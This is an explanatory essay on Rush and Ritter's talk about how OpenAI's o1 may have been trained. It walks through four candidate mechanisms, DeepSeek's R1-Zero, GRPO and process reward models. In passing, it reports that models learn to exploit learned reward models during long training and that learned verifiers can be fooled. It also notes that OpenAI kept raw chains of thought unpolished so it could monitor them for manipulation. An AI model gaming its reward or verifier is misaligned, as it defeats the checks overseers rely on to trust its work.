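# Sasha Rush's "Speculations on Test-Time Scaling" and early theories of how OpenAI's o1 worked

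## The o1 announcement, the talk and the clues it started from

*Speculations on Test-Time Scaling*, a talk given by Sasha Rush and Daniel Ritter in the autumn of 2024, is about how OpenAI's language model o1 might work. OpenAI had announced that o1 reasons at length before it answers, and that it answers better the longer it reasons, but had not explained how it trained the model to do this. Rush and Ritter went through the public research, talked to people in the field and narrowed the possibilities to four mechanisms, which they called suspects.

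A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and its chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning it writes before the final answer. Test-time compute is the computation a trained model uses to answer a question, as opposed to the computation used to train it. A longer chain of thought uses more test-time compute because each token requires another pass through the network.

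### What OpenAI disclosed and what it withheld

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, on 12 September 2024, together with a smaller model, o1-mini. Willison (2024) recalled in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* that rumours about them had already circulated under the codename "strawberry". The main document is OpenAI's blog post *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). Its central evidence is o1's performance on the AIME, a fifteen-problem exam for the strongest high-school mathematicians in the United States. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without the new training, solved 12% of the 2024 problems on average. With one sampled answer per problem (pass@1), o1 solved 74%. It reached 83% when OpenAI sampled 64 answers and took the most common one, and 93% when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000.

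The post also contained the two scatter plots that set off most of the discussion. Both show o1's pass@1 accuracy on the AIME rising steadily with compute, which is plotted on a logarithmic scale. The compute is used for reinforcement learning during training in one plot and for answering in the other. The essay *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* describes the test-time line as a constant rate of gain per unit of log compute, which means that each doubling of compute adds roughly the same number of points. Phillip Isola, lecturing at MIT that autumn (Isola (2024)), pointed out that the test-time slope looks steeper than the training slope.

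Besides the scores, OpenAI published a handful of o1-preview's chains of thought on hard problems. Ordinary users saw only a model-written summary. OpenAI gave several reasons for hiding the raw chains. It wanted to be able to monitor them for signs of manipulation, which meant not training them to be presentable, and it did not want to show users reasoning that had not been trained in this way. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage. In a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, Brown compared the decision to keeping a model's weights private. OpenAI also kept the training recipe private. It has since marked o1 as deprecated.

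### The talk and its reading list

The title slide lists two affiliations, Cornell and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. Rush created the accompanying reading list, *awesome-o1*, on 16 October 2024, according to the copy at Ecosyste.ms, *awesome-o1* (2024). The slides' bibliography gives 29 October as the date the pair consulted OpenAI's post, so they finished the slides that day or later.

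Rush and Ritter listed their sources on one slide as discussions with experts, a survey of the public literature, and rumours from social media. They thanked twenty-one people by name, at least nine of whom wrote papers that appear in the slides' bibliography or on the reading list, so the experts and the literature are less independent than they look on the slide. If OpenAI had used something nobody outside had published, the experts and the literature would probably both have missed it.

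The reading list is a bibliography of papers "presumed to be related" to o1, grouped under six questions. The first is what one would like to work, and it covers the early tricks: chain of thought, taking a majority vote over several answers, and arranging reasoning as a tree. The second is why any of this might be possible, and the evidence there all comes from games such as Go, chess and poker. The third is whether reasoning can be a "verifiable game", and it covers work on judging answers and steps. The fourth is whether a judge of answers can make a better language model, and it includes the papers on retraining a model on its own successes. The fifth is whether language models can learn to plan, a section Rush labelled "the most speculative". The sixth is whether all this leads to test-time scaling. The list had 424 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub within two weeks, and SourcePulse's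 *awesome-o1* page showed 1,208 about a year after its creation.

### Why the talk began with search

The slides cover four older results about search before any clues about o1. Search here means computation that explores possible solutions instead of producing one straight away.

Rush frames the talk with Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argues that AI researchers keep building their own knowledge into systems, that this helps for a while and then stalls, and that breakthroughs come from scaling up two general methods, search and learning. According to Deciphr AI's machine-made notes on the talk, *Speculations on Test-Time Scaling (o1)*, Rush added that the previous five years had gone almost wholly into learning. On that reading, o1 was an advance in search, which researchers had neglected.

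The next slide quotes Noam Brown, whose presence on the o1 team was itself a clue to what OpenAI was doing. Brown had built poker programs before joining OpenAI. He wrote that researchers "simply didn't know how much of a difference scaling up search would make", and that knowing it earlier would have changed the direction of his PhD. According to slides for a Stanford course (2026), a Carnegie Mellon bot lost an 80,000-hand match to four professionals in 2015. Its successor Libratus, which the reading list describes as a poker bot "built by scaling search", reached superhuman play in 2017. Irpan (2024) notes that Brown was lecturing on the power of planning in May 2024, four months before o1's release.

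Andy Jones tested the intuition in a 2021 paper on board games, plotting a curve that compared compute at training time with compute at playing time in a controlled setting. Isola explains the result as a trade-off in which a program can reach the same playing strength with less training if it searches more at each move, and vice versa.

The fourth result applies the idea to language. In 2021 Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI had one model write many solutions to a school mathematics problem, and trained a second model to judge which were correct and choose among them. According to Deciphr AI's notes on the talk, this extra work at test time gave better accuracy than simply training the first model on good solutions.

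All this makes search a reasonable guess for how o1 worked, but only a guess. A board game has fixed rules, a modest number of legal moves and an undisputed winner. Brown told Sequoia Capital that the tree search behind AlphaGo, the program that beat top human players at Go, worked well in that game but did not work in poker. He said that o1, unlike the game programs, had a way of thinking longer that carried over to many domains.

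### Reading one sentence closely

Most of the talk's inferences about o1 depend on one sentence in OpenAI's post. In it, OpenAI describes a "highly data-efficient training process" in which a "large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm" teaches the model to "think productively using its chain of thought". Rush and Ritter inferred something from each phrase.

In reinforcement learning, a model tries something and receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Rush and Ritter inferred that o1's scores came from verifiable problems, those where a program can check the final answer. This is not in OpenAI's sentence, but the same post has some circumstantial support for it. Human raters preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o by a large margin in data analysis, coding and mathematics, but did not prefer it on some ordinary writing tasks. Rewarding checkable answers would produce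 roughly this pattern. The pattern also fits the slightly different explanation Brown gave in the Sequoia interview, that extra thinking helps in such subjects because a correct solution is much easier to recognise than to find.

They took the phrase "chain of thought" to mean that the test-time work happens inside the token stream. On this view, o1 writes one long text and does any searching within it, with no outer program to branch, score and prune. This was less obvious at the time than it sounds now. Nathan Lambert had first guessed that o1 ran a shallow search with a judge checking each step, but he argued the reverse in his newsletter Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* (2024). Part of his difficulty had been the test-time plot, which seems to require a setting for how much compute the model spends. Lambert suggested that OpenAI could have made the plot without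 one by sampling the model many times on each problem, grouping the answers by how many tokens they used, and plotting the accuracy of each group.

A remark from OpenAI fits the single-text reading. At OpenAI's forum event *Learning to Reason with LLMs* on 3 October 2024, an audience member asked how the model decides how much test-time compute to spend. One of the researchers replied that for now "it's up to the model".

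The slide paraphrases "data-efficient" as "bounded set of problems", which is the weakest of the inferences. "Data-efficient" could mean that the training used few problems, that it used few human-written labels, or that it used data more efficiently than ordinary pretraining on internet text. None of these readings indicates how much computation the training used.

### Assumptions and observed behaviours

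Rush and Ritter then made three working assumptions: the finished o1 is a single language model that writes a coherent chain of thought, it did not learn by following expert examples, and its reasoning behaviours were learned rather than programmed in.

o1's 74% score on the AIME supports the first, since OpenAI got it from one sample per problem. The 83% and 93% scores relied on procedures outside the model, and OpenAI reported them separately.

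For the second, the slides quote an OpenAI video in which the speaker says that the obvious way to train a reasoner is to have people write out their thought processes, but that reinforcement learning on the model's own chains of thought did "even better". Giambattista Parascandolo gave a practical reason at the OpenAI forum: people rarely write down their inner monologue, so there is little such writing to learn from.

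The third assumption rests on statements by OpenAI employees. In a Sequoia Capital interview, Hunter Lightman described reading chains in which a newly trained model got stuck, wrote that something was wrong and stepped back. He had not expected this from a system that only predicts the next token. Brown said in the same interview that such abilities appeared "almost emergently" once the model could think for longer. Both accounts are first-hand, but the interviewer had just acknowledged that there was only so much they could say, and "emergent" leaves open what was already in the training data.

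OpenAI's sample chains gave the talk something firmer to explain. Rush and Ritter picked out four behaviours:

- Outlining. Asked for a short program that transposes a matrix, the model first writes a numbered plan: take in the text, strip the spaces, split it into rows, build the array.
- Planning. Given a coded message and one decoded example, it lists options to try, starting with a letter-for-letter mapping. After many failures it finds the rule, which is to average the alphabet positions of each pair of letters.
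- Backtracking. Partway through some polynomial algebra it writes "Wait, actually, this may not help us directly" and turns to another approach.
- Self-evaluation. On a multiple-choice question it goes through the options and asks itself of one, "Is that a good explanation? Hmm."

OpenAI chose these samples, so they don't show how often o1 behaves this way. Still, a candidate mechanism should make it plausible that a model comes to write like this, and the talk criticizes some candidates for not doing so.

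### The notation

All four suspects can be described with the same simple math. The question is x, the reasoning steps are z1 to zT, and the final answer is y. The running example in the slides is a word problem about the total number of pieces of fruit in four baskets. Three baskets hold 9 apples, 15 oranges and 14 bananas each, and the fourth holds two fewer of each fruit.

In the sample solution, z1 is "Let's solve step-by-step". Then z2 counts one full basket (9 + 15 + 14 = 38), z3 multiplies that by three to get 114, z4 counts the fourth basket (7 + 13 + 12 = 32), and z5 adds 114 and 32. The answer y is 146. The model samples the steps one after another, each depending on the earlier ones, and then samples the answer. The number of steps, T, measures the test-time compute.

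A different chain could reach the same answer. Four full baskets would hold 152, and taking away the six missing pieces gives 146. The probability that the model answers y is therefore an average over every chain it might write:

p(y | x) = E[ p(y | x, z) ], with z drawn from p(z | x)

Majority vote, also called self-consistency, is the simplest way to use this fact. It samples N complete chains, ignores their reasoning, and returns the most common answer. If five samples gave 146, 152, 146, 38 and 146, it would return 146. Majority vote takes N times the compute of a single sample, but needs no training and no way to check whether an answer is correct.

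Training requires a verifier, which is anything that judges whether an answer is right. In the talk, it is a function Ver(y) that returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. It can be a pattern match against the known answer for mathematics, a set of unit tests for code, or an exam key for science. Rush and Ritter assumed that an automatic verifier is available during training but not at test time, when nobody knows the answer.

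They flagged this as a simplification. OpenAI's published work had mostly concerned learned verifiers, which are models trained on many annotated attempts to judge answers, and the 93% AIME score shows that the company had some sort of learned scorer for o1. Unlike an answer key, a learned verifier can be fooled. If enough strange solutions are sampled, it will accept some wrong ones, so accuracy can level off or even fall as the number of samples grows, according to Deciphr AI's notes.

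With a verifier in hand the goal is to adjust the model's parameters, θ, so that verified answers become as probable as possible across all the training questions:

maximise over θ: Σ log p(Ver(y) = 1 | x; θ) = Σ log E[ p(Ver(y) = 1 | x, z; θ) ]

The expectation, E, is difficult to compute. The training data contain questions and a means of checking answers but no chains of reasoning, so the average runs over every chain the model could possibly write, which is too many to enumerate. The objective also depends only on whether the final answer is correct, so both routes to 146 count equally, as would a muddled one whose errors happened to cancel. Rush and Ritter left aside several choices they called important in practice, including which reinforcement learning algorithm to use, whether to sample from the current version of the model, and how tightly to limit its drift from where it started.

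### The four suspects

The candidate explanations for o1 are four ways of finding good chains of thought to learn from. In Guess + Check, the model samples many chains, the verifier discards the failures, and the model trains on the rest. Process Rewards adds guidance during the reasoning, usually from a learned model that scores intermediate steps, then checks and trains in the same way. Search / AlphaZero, named after the program that mastered chess by playing itself, explores a branching tree of partial solutions and repeatedly trains both the model and its guide on the outcomes. Learning to Correct starts with a failed chain, searches for a repair that succeeds, and trains on the whole sequence, including the mistake.

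Others quickly took up the scheme. Lambert, one of the twenty-one experts the slides thank, built his December post around the four names and argued for dropping two. Isola recommended the tutorial to his MIT class as a source for a lecture on how o1 "presumably" works. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) cites Rush and Ritter for the speculation that OpenAI's silence provoked. It then turns to R1, the reasoning model whose training procedure the Chinese company DeepSeek published in January 2025.

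## Guess and check: sampling solutions and training on the correct ones

Guess + Check, the simplest of the four suspects, trains a model on its own attempts that pass the verifier. Rush and Ritter presented it as a form of expectation maximisation (EM), a standard statistical method for fitting a model when part of the data, in this case the reasoning, is missing.

### The loop

EM alternates between filling in the missing data with the current model (the E-step) and refitting the model as though the filled-in data were real (the M-step). In the talk's version:

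- E-step: for each question x, sample N chains z with their answers y, and keep the set Z of chains whose answers pass the verifier.
- M-step: choose new parameters θ′ that maximise Σ log p(z | x; θ) over the chains in Z.

The original objective is hard to compute because it averages over every possible chain, and sampling avoids that average. The model generates chains in proportion to their probability, and the verifier removes the ones that fail. The remaining chains are a fair sample from the distribution over chains that lead to a correct answer, which is the distribution the E-step needs.

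Suppose the model reaches 146 in 4 of 16 attempts at the fruit-basket question. The E-step keeps those four chains and drops the other twelve, and the M-step makes the four more probable. If this were the only question and the fit were perfect, the model would then write only those four chains, and its accuracy would rise from 25% to 100% in one round. With thousands of questions sharing one set of parameters, each round helps much less, so the loop repeats with new samples from the improved model.

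The slides trace this idea to a 1995 paper on self-training and list several versions for language models. The best known is STaR, which Eric Zelikman and colleagues published in 2022. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, point out that STaR takes only one solution per question and restarts each round from the original pretrained model. On difficult problems, STaR also puts the correct answer in the prompt so that the model can work towards it and learn from questions it can't yet solve alone.

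*Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) describes ReST, a 2023 method, as alternating between sampling from the current model and improving the model on that batch. ReST-EM, which Avi Singh and colleagues published later in 2023, is closest to the formula above. It samples solutions, keeps those that pass, fine-tunes on them, and repeats the process a few times. The talk used ReST-EM as its empirical example. Singh and colleagues found that Google's PaLM 2 models did better on mathematics and coding after this training than after fine-tuning on human-written solutions alone, and that the method scaled well with model size.

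The sampled chains, each marked pass or fail, can also be used to train a verifier that chooses among answers at test time. The scoring function behind o1's 93% on the AIME might have been a verifier like this.

When Rush and Ritter assessed Guess + Check as an explanation of o1, they noted in its favor that it is "extremely simple and scalable" and had worked before. But they knew of no evidence that it teaches a model to correct itself or to plan, and they considered it an inefficient way to search.

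The inefficiency gets worse as solutions get longer. If a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time, about one attempt in nine will be correct throughout. With forty steps, it is about one in 7,500. Every failed attempt also runs to the end before anything checks it, and a question the model never solves contributes nothing to training.

The doubt about self-correction is also reasonable, because the method treats a chain that goes wrong and recovers the same as one that goes straight to the answer. Recovery becomes more common only if the model already does it sometimes and is more likely to reach the correct answer when it does.

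### R1-Zero

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1-Zero, which tested the idea at a scale nobody outside the big laboratories had reported. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives a fairly complete description. Training started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had pretrained on text but not yet trained to follow instructions. DeepSeek prompted the model to write its reasoning and then its answer, each inside its own pair of tags, and gave no advice on how to reason.

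The rewards came from fixed rules. The accuracy reward depended on whether a mathematical answer matched the known result or code passed its test cases. A format reward of equal weight depended on whether the reasoning was inside its tags. DeepSeek used no learned reward model for reasoning tasks because, in its experience, models learn to exploit such reward models during long training. The verifier was therefore the automatic kind that Rush and Ritter had assumed for simplicity.

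DeepSeek trained for 10,400 steps, sampling 16 answers to each of 32 questions per step. That comes to about 5.3 million answers, over 1.6 passes through roughly 208,000 questions. The model generated 8,192 answers at a time, enough for 16 steps, so it produced new training data about 650 times, compared with only a few times in ReST-EM.

Pass@1 on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and a majority vote over several answers reached 86.7%. These figures come from the revised paper; the January 2025 version reported 71.0% for pass@1. The answers also grew steadily longer, although no reward depended on length. After 8,200 steps, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and length jumped. A reward for correct answers was enough to make a model use more test-time compute and benefit from it, which is probably the result most relevant to o1.

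Rush soon published a post-mortem, which thezvi quotes in *On DeepSeek's r1*. Rush recalled that the talk had considered four possibilities of increasing difficulty, and concluded, "The answer is the best one! It's just Guess and Check." DeepSeek had also tried process rewards and tree search but gave up on both.

R1-Zero counts as guess and check by the talk's own definitions, because it samples whole chains of thought, checks the final answers and learns from the result, without intermediate guidance or tree search. But its reinforcement learning algorithm also learns from wrong answers, while the loop on the slides trains only on correct ones.

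### What GRPO does with wrong answers

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) scores each answer against the others for the same question. If the G sampled answers receive rewards r1 to rG, the advantage of answer i is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r1, …, rG)) / std(r1, …, rG)

where std is the standard deviation. Training makes the tokens of an answer more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative, by an amount that depends on the size of the advantage. The full objective also limits how far the model can move in one update and how far it can drift from a reference copy.

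In the fruit-basket example, 4 of the 16 answers are correct. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. If all 16 follow the required format, the format reward raises every score equally and doesn't change the advantages. Rejection sampling would give the 4 correct answers equal weight and discard the other 12.

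The size of the advantage also depends on how hard the question is. When only 1 answer in 16 is correct, that answer gets +3.87 and each failure gets −0.26. When 15 are correct, each gets +0.26 and the single failure gets −3.87. GRPO therefore weights rare successes and rare mistakes most heavily. When all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question has no effect on the update.

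Plain rejection sampling gives easy questions more weight in the training set than hard ones. An easy question contributes fifteen chains and a hard one contributes one. In an experiment by Chaudhry, about a third of the questions were hard, but they supplied only 595 of the 7,961 chains that passed the filter.

### Whether the discarded answers matter

DeepSeek had compared the two approaches a year before R1, in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO. On a model with 1.3 billion parameters, rejection sampling worked better when the samples came from the current model than when they all came from the starting model, and GRPO worked better still. GRPO's lead is hard to interpret, though, because GRPO used scores from a learned reward model, while rejection sampling only checked the answer.

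Later studies removed that complication. Xiong and colleagues trained on a pool of about 860,000 mathematics problems and drew new samples at every iteration. In *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (2026), Carrino, Sassella and colleagues trained much smaller models on 1,800 school mathematics problems. Chaudhry used 73 synthetic counting problems and, in the main comparison, drew the rejection samples only once, from the untrained model.

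| Study | Model | Accuracy before training | Trained on successes only | Trained with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 23.6% | 52.3% (56.1% in an improved version) | 56.3% |
| Carrino and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.8% | 36.0% | 37.3% |
| Carrino and colleagues | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 19.8% | 8.7% | 25.6% |
| Chaudhry | Qwen3-4B | 67.3% | 66.9% (70.1% after three rounds) | 77.8% |

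The benchmarks differ, so only comparisons within a row mean much. Rejection sampling does surprisingly well in the study by Xiong and colleagues, which has by far the most data. Their improved version adds two corrections from reinforcement learning, one that adjusts for slightly outdated samples and one that caps the size of each update. It scores 0.2 points below GRPO. Their ablations suggest that much of GRPO's success comes from ignoring questions on which every answer is wrong. A simpler algorithm that trained on those questions did noticeably worse.

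Chaudhry's much larger gap comes from a setting that puts rejection sampling at a disadvantage. Drawing new samples in three rounds recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points, but GRPO refreshed its samples 300 times, and nobody tested rejection sampling with that many rounds. Carrino and colleagues conclude that negative feedback is essential, but their English mathematics results show a large effect only in the smallest model, and the difference for the 1.5-billion-parameter model is about one point.

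The gap also seems to depend on how long training lasts. In experiments by Xiong and colleagues, the improved rejection sampling learned faster than GRPO for about 100 iterations, then slowed, and GRPO overtook it. They traced the slowdown to falling entropy, meaning the model's answers had become too alike for it to find new solutions.

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, found the same loss of variety when they separated learning from correct answers and learning from wrong ones. A 7-billion-parameter model that learned only from correct answers became more accurate on its first attempt, but with more than eight attempts per problem it solved fewer problems than it had before this training. Learning only from wrong answers improved results at every number of attempts and often matched GRPO. They argue that penalising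 a wrong token spreads its probability over the alternatives the model already considered plausible, whereas rewarding a correct token takes probability from every alternative, including those that lead to other correct solutions.

Wrong answers can also help a model tell good steps from bad ones. Rejection sampling trains on every step of a solution that reaches the right answer, including any mistaken steps. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, measured this in an artificial grammar where a program can check every step. The model had to reduce a string of symbols to a single target symbol, and the harder problems were too long to finish within the token limit without shortcuts.

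Both methods produced shortcuts, but those from rejection sampling were mostly invalid. GRPO increasingly favoured valid ones that combined several steps into one, probably because it compares failed attempts with successful ones, and bad steps appear more often in the failed ones. Rejection sampling again led early and then levelled off. The GRPO model went on to solve, within 16 attempts, problems that the pretrained model had rarely or never solved in 1,024.

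That last result is some evidence against the worry raised in the talk that guessing and checking can't teach new strategies, at least when training also uses the failed attempts. But Chaudhry found that GRPO made a model more reliable without widening the set of problems it could solve at all. With 64 attempts per problem, the model without GRPO solved 98.0% of a hundred test problems, and the GRPO models solved about 96%. The test could hardly have shown any widening, though, because the model already solved nearly every problem without GRPO.

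Even chains that end in a wrong answer can be useful training data. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) describes fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter model on 19,000 long chains of this kind from an R1 dataset. The model improved a great deal and performed only 5 to 10% worse than one trained on correct chains. Long chains often contain useful reflection and alternative approaches even when the answer is wrong.

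On balance, "just Guess and Check" describes R1-Zero's architecture correctly but somewhat understates its training. With plentiful data and constantly refreshed samples, discarding the failures seems to do little harm at first. The harm appears late in training and on hard problems, and R1-Zero's run was long. It used about thirteen times as many samples as Xiong and colleagues had drawn when their rejection sampling began to slow. The models are too different for a firm prediction, but a version of R1-Zero that discarded its failures might well have levelled off sooner. Nobody has published that experiment at DeepSeek's scale.

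Rejection sampling and reinforcement learning are also more alike than their names suggest. *NFT* (2025) proves that a supervised method that also uses wrong answers makes the same update as GRPO when all samples come from the current model.

### From R1 back to o1

R1, the finished model, scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, against 79.2% for the December 2024 version of o1. That year's two exams had 30 problems in total, so the difference is well under one problem. Xiong and colleagues left the AIME out of their own comparison because results on so few problems were too noisy. The AIME is also only one test, and thezvi judged R1 to be a notch below o1 in overall quality.

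R1 isn't a pure case of guess and check either, because DeepSeek first trained it on some example chains of thought and partway through used literal rejection sampling, fine-tuning the model on filtered samples. But R1-Zero was trained without these extra stages and scored only 1.9 points lower on the AIME, so they can't account for most of R1's mathematical ability.

So the simple method is enough to reach a score like o1's, at least with a base model as strong as DeepSeek-V3. This reduces the need for the more elaborate suspects as explanations, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI avoided them. Two labs can reach the same score by different methods, and OpenAI had a head start with learned verifiers, which DeepSeek chose not to use. OpenAI also began without knowing what would work, and may have kept components that later turned out to be unnecessary. DeepSeek-V3 wasn't entirely independent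 of OpenAI, because some web pages in its pretraining data contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

After R1's release, ARC Prize, which runs a reasoning benchmark, wrote that everyone still had to speculate about o1 because its design was closed. It guessed that human experts and automated systems had labelled the intermediate steps, a method quite unlike R1-Zero's. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, also noted that the exact workings of o1 remained unknown outside OpenAI.

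In January 2025 Mark Chen, who led research at OpenAI, publicly congratulated DeepSeek and wrote that it had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. This is the best evidence for Rush's verdict, because Chen knew both methods. But "some of the core ideas" might mean only large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought, which OpenAI had already announced.

OpenAI's February 2025 paper on competitive programming also fits the simple account. For a programming olympiad, OpenAI had given a version of o1 an elaborate hand-designed procedure that sampled many programs and chose among them. Its successor o3 did better without that procedure, after more reinforcement learning. In the August 2025 model card for its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI said it had trained them with reinforcement learning on chains of thought, much as it had trained o3. These statements don't identify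 the algorithm used for o1, or rule out a learned judge of intermediate steps during its training.

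## Process rewards and tree search: guidance during the reasoning

Guess and check evaluates a chain only after it reaches an answer, so it uses most of its computation on chains that went wrong early. Process Rewards and Search / AlphaZero evaluate chains while they are still being generated. Many researchers in late 2024 thought o1 must depend on something like this. Then the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI published reasoning models that scored about as well as o1 without evaluating partial chains.

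### Scoring a partial chain

A process reward model (PRM) takes a question and the reasoning so far, and scores the latest step. In this theory of o1, the scores steer the model towards promising chains while it is still generating them, and the checking and training then work as in guess and check.

OpenAI had worked on PRMs before. Hunter Lightman, later a member of the o1 team, was first author of its 2023 paper *Let's Verify Step by Step*. Lightman and colleagues paid people to label individual steps in a model's mathematical solutions, and collected about 800,000 labels. When used to choose the best of 1,860 solutions to each test problem, their PRM picked a correct one 78% of the time, compared with 72% for a model trained only on final answers.

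Human labels are good but costly, as *FreePRM* (2025) points out. *Math-Shepherd*, a 2023 paper by Peiyi Wang and colleagues, replaced the annotators with rollouts. The model completes the solution N times from a given step, and the step's score is the share of completions that reach a correct answer:

r(z_t) = (1/N) Σ Ver(y_n)

If the model correctly counts 32 pieces in the fourth fruit basket, and 6 of 8 completions from there reach 146, the step scores 0.75. If it writes 36 because it subtracted two pieces of fruit instead of six, a completion can reach 146 only by correcting the mistake. If one in eight does, the step scores 0.125.

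The score measures the chance of success, which isn't quite the same as correctness. A mistake that the model usually repairs will score well, and a correct step towards a difficult calculation may score badly. The score is also imprecise, because with only eight samples the 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.15. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, estimate that the method needs about ten times as many rollouts as sampling whole answers.

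Rollouts also need a verifier, which Rush assumed was available only during training. A process reward model (PRM) gets around this by learning to predict the rollout scores. After training, it no longer needs the verifier, so it can also guide the model at test time.

The PRM can be a language model that writes out its assessment, perhaps with its own chain of thought, before giving a score. Researchers call this a generative verifier. A comparison in Moonshot's report *Kimi k1.5* (2025) suggests that writing out the assessment might help, although it concerns judges of final answers rather than of individual steps. In manual spot checks, a judge that reasoned before deciding was right 98.5% of the time, compared with about 84.4% for a conventional judge trained on a similar number of examples.

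Generative verifiers appealed to Rush and Ritter because a verifier and the model it guides could share one stream of text. Lines in o1's reasoning such as "Is that a good explanation? Hmm." might come from a built-in verifier. Process rewards would then be compatible with the assumption that o1 is a single model.

"Speculations on Test-Time Scaling" says in favour of process rewards that intermediate guides are effective and avoid some of the difficulties of having a learned verifier judge a complete solution. It also gives two points against them. Such guidance might not be enough to produce planning, and OpenAI would have had to find a way to combine the generator and the guide in one chain of thought.

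### From expert iteration to tree search

Search / AlphaZero follows expert iteration, a scheme that Thomas Anthony and colleagues described in 2017. The current model and guide search for solutions, the verifier labels the results, and the model and guide both train on the labelled results. Search finds better solutions than the model would write unaided, and training makes the model more likely to produce them, so the next search starts from a stronger model.

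AlphaZero did this with games against itself. The talk's example for language was V-STaR, a 2024 method that trains a verifier on the correct and incorrect solutions a model has produced. But V-STaR ranks complete solutions and doesn't search a tree, so it is better evidence for the alternation between model and judge than for tree search.

Beam search is a simple way to search step by step. If it keeps two partial chains and samples four next steps for each, the guide scores all eight extended chains and the search keeps the best two. During training, rollouts can supply the scores directly. Beam search can't return to a chain it has dropped, even if the guide scored that chain too low.

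Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) keeps its options open by storing the whole tree. For every partial chain it records the number of visits, N, and the number of those visits that ended in a correct answer, w. Each round has four stages:

- Selection: walk down the tree from the question to a partial chain with no continuations yet.
- Expansion: sample about five possible next steps and pick one at random.
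- Rollout: let the model write the rest of the solution.
- Backpropagation: check the answer, then update N and w for every partial chain on the path.

The slides give a standard formula for choosing a branch during selection:

w(z_1:t) / N(z_1:t) + α √( ln N(z_1:t−1) / N(z_1:t) )

The first term is the branch's success rate. The second is a bonus for rarely tried branches, weighted by α.

With α = 1 and a parent with 10 visits, a branch with 6 wins in 8 visits scores 0.75 + 0.54, or about 1.29. A branch with 1 win in 2 visits scores 0.50 + 1.07, or about 1.57, so the search explores it despite its lower success rate. If that attempt fails, its record becomes 1 win in 3 and its score drops to about 1.23. The other branch now scores about 1.30, so the search returns to it. If α were below about 0.47, the search would have chosen the more successful branch from the start.

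The finished tree also provides preference pairs for training. Two branches from the same point form a pair when one does better, and the model can learn to favour the better continuation instead of copying whole chains.

Rush and Ritter's talk gave two points in favour of tree search. It had the strongest precedent of any candidate explanation, AlphaZero, and it offers an obvious way to use more compute on search during training. They also raised three objections. Keeping many unfinished states open takes a lot of resources, the algorithm is more complicated than the alternatives, and OpenAI's comments and the rumours were evidence against tree search. In a question session for developers, for example, an OpenAI representative said that o1 was a "model" and "not a system".

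### Why so many people expected search

In *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), Zeng, Cheng and colleagues at Fudan University and Shanghai AI Laboratory set out a roadmap for reproducing o1. They divided the work into four parts: giving a model human-like reasoning habits, designing rewards, searching, and learning from what the search finds. They treated search as the way o1 thinks, and wanted to use it both to generate training data and to answer questions.

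Their reasons were that search scales with compute and had worked in AlphaGo. These are good reasons to try search, but they aren't evidence that OpenAI used it. Zeng and colleagues also warned that more search at test time can make results worse, because it exposes the model and its judge to cases that neither was trained on.

Nathan Lambert had the same expectation at first but later moved away from it. In Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1*, from September 2024, he wrote that o1 was "definitely trained with an RL-based 'search' algorithm". He was less sure that it also searched at test time, but the price suggested to him that it did. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for o1-preview, not far below the $75 that Anthropic had charged for its large Claude 3 Opus model at launch, yet Lambert thought o1 was no bigger than GPT-4o. He guessed that the extra compute went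 into writing several candidates for each reasoning step, which o1 then rated itself, acting as both generator and PRM. He also doubted that a model writing a single chain of reasoning could recover from a mistake without some kind of grading.

On 4 December 2024 Lambert published an essay that dropped process rewards and search as explanations for o1. He had deliberately assumed that o1 used neither and worked out how it could do without them. He answered "No" to the question of whether OpenAI used MCTS during training. He couldn't see how a language model would reliably produce one step at a time while branching and getting each branch checked. In his team's experiments, which rewarded only outcomes, he had also seen a model write things like "wait, let me check that" when training ran for longer than was useful.

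OpenAI had disclosed nothing decisive in between, so Lambert's change of view is better evidence about the arguments than about how o1 worked. He also did not drop intermediate feedback altogether. He still thought OpenAI used language models to find where a failed chain of reasoning had gone wrong and to write a better continuation, which he admitted was close in spirit to process rewards.

The day after R1's release, Lambert promised a post on the "demise" of PRMs and MCTS in Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs*. He also now explained o1's price more simply, saying that long outputs are expensive to serve and that OpenAI had been the only seller.

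### DeepSeek's failed attempts

DeepSeek had tried both methods while developing R1. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the *Nature* version of the R1 paper, describes what went wrong.

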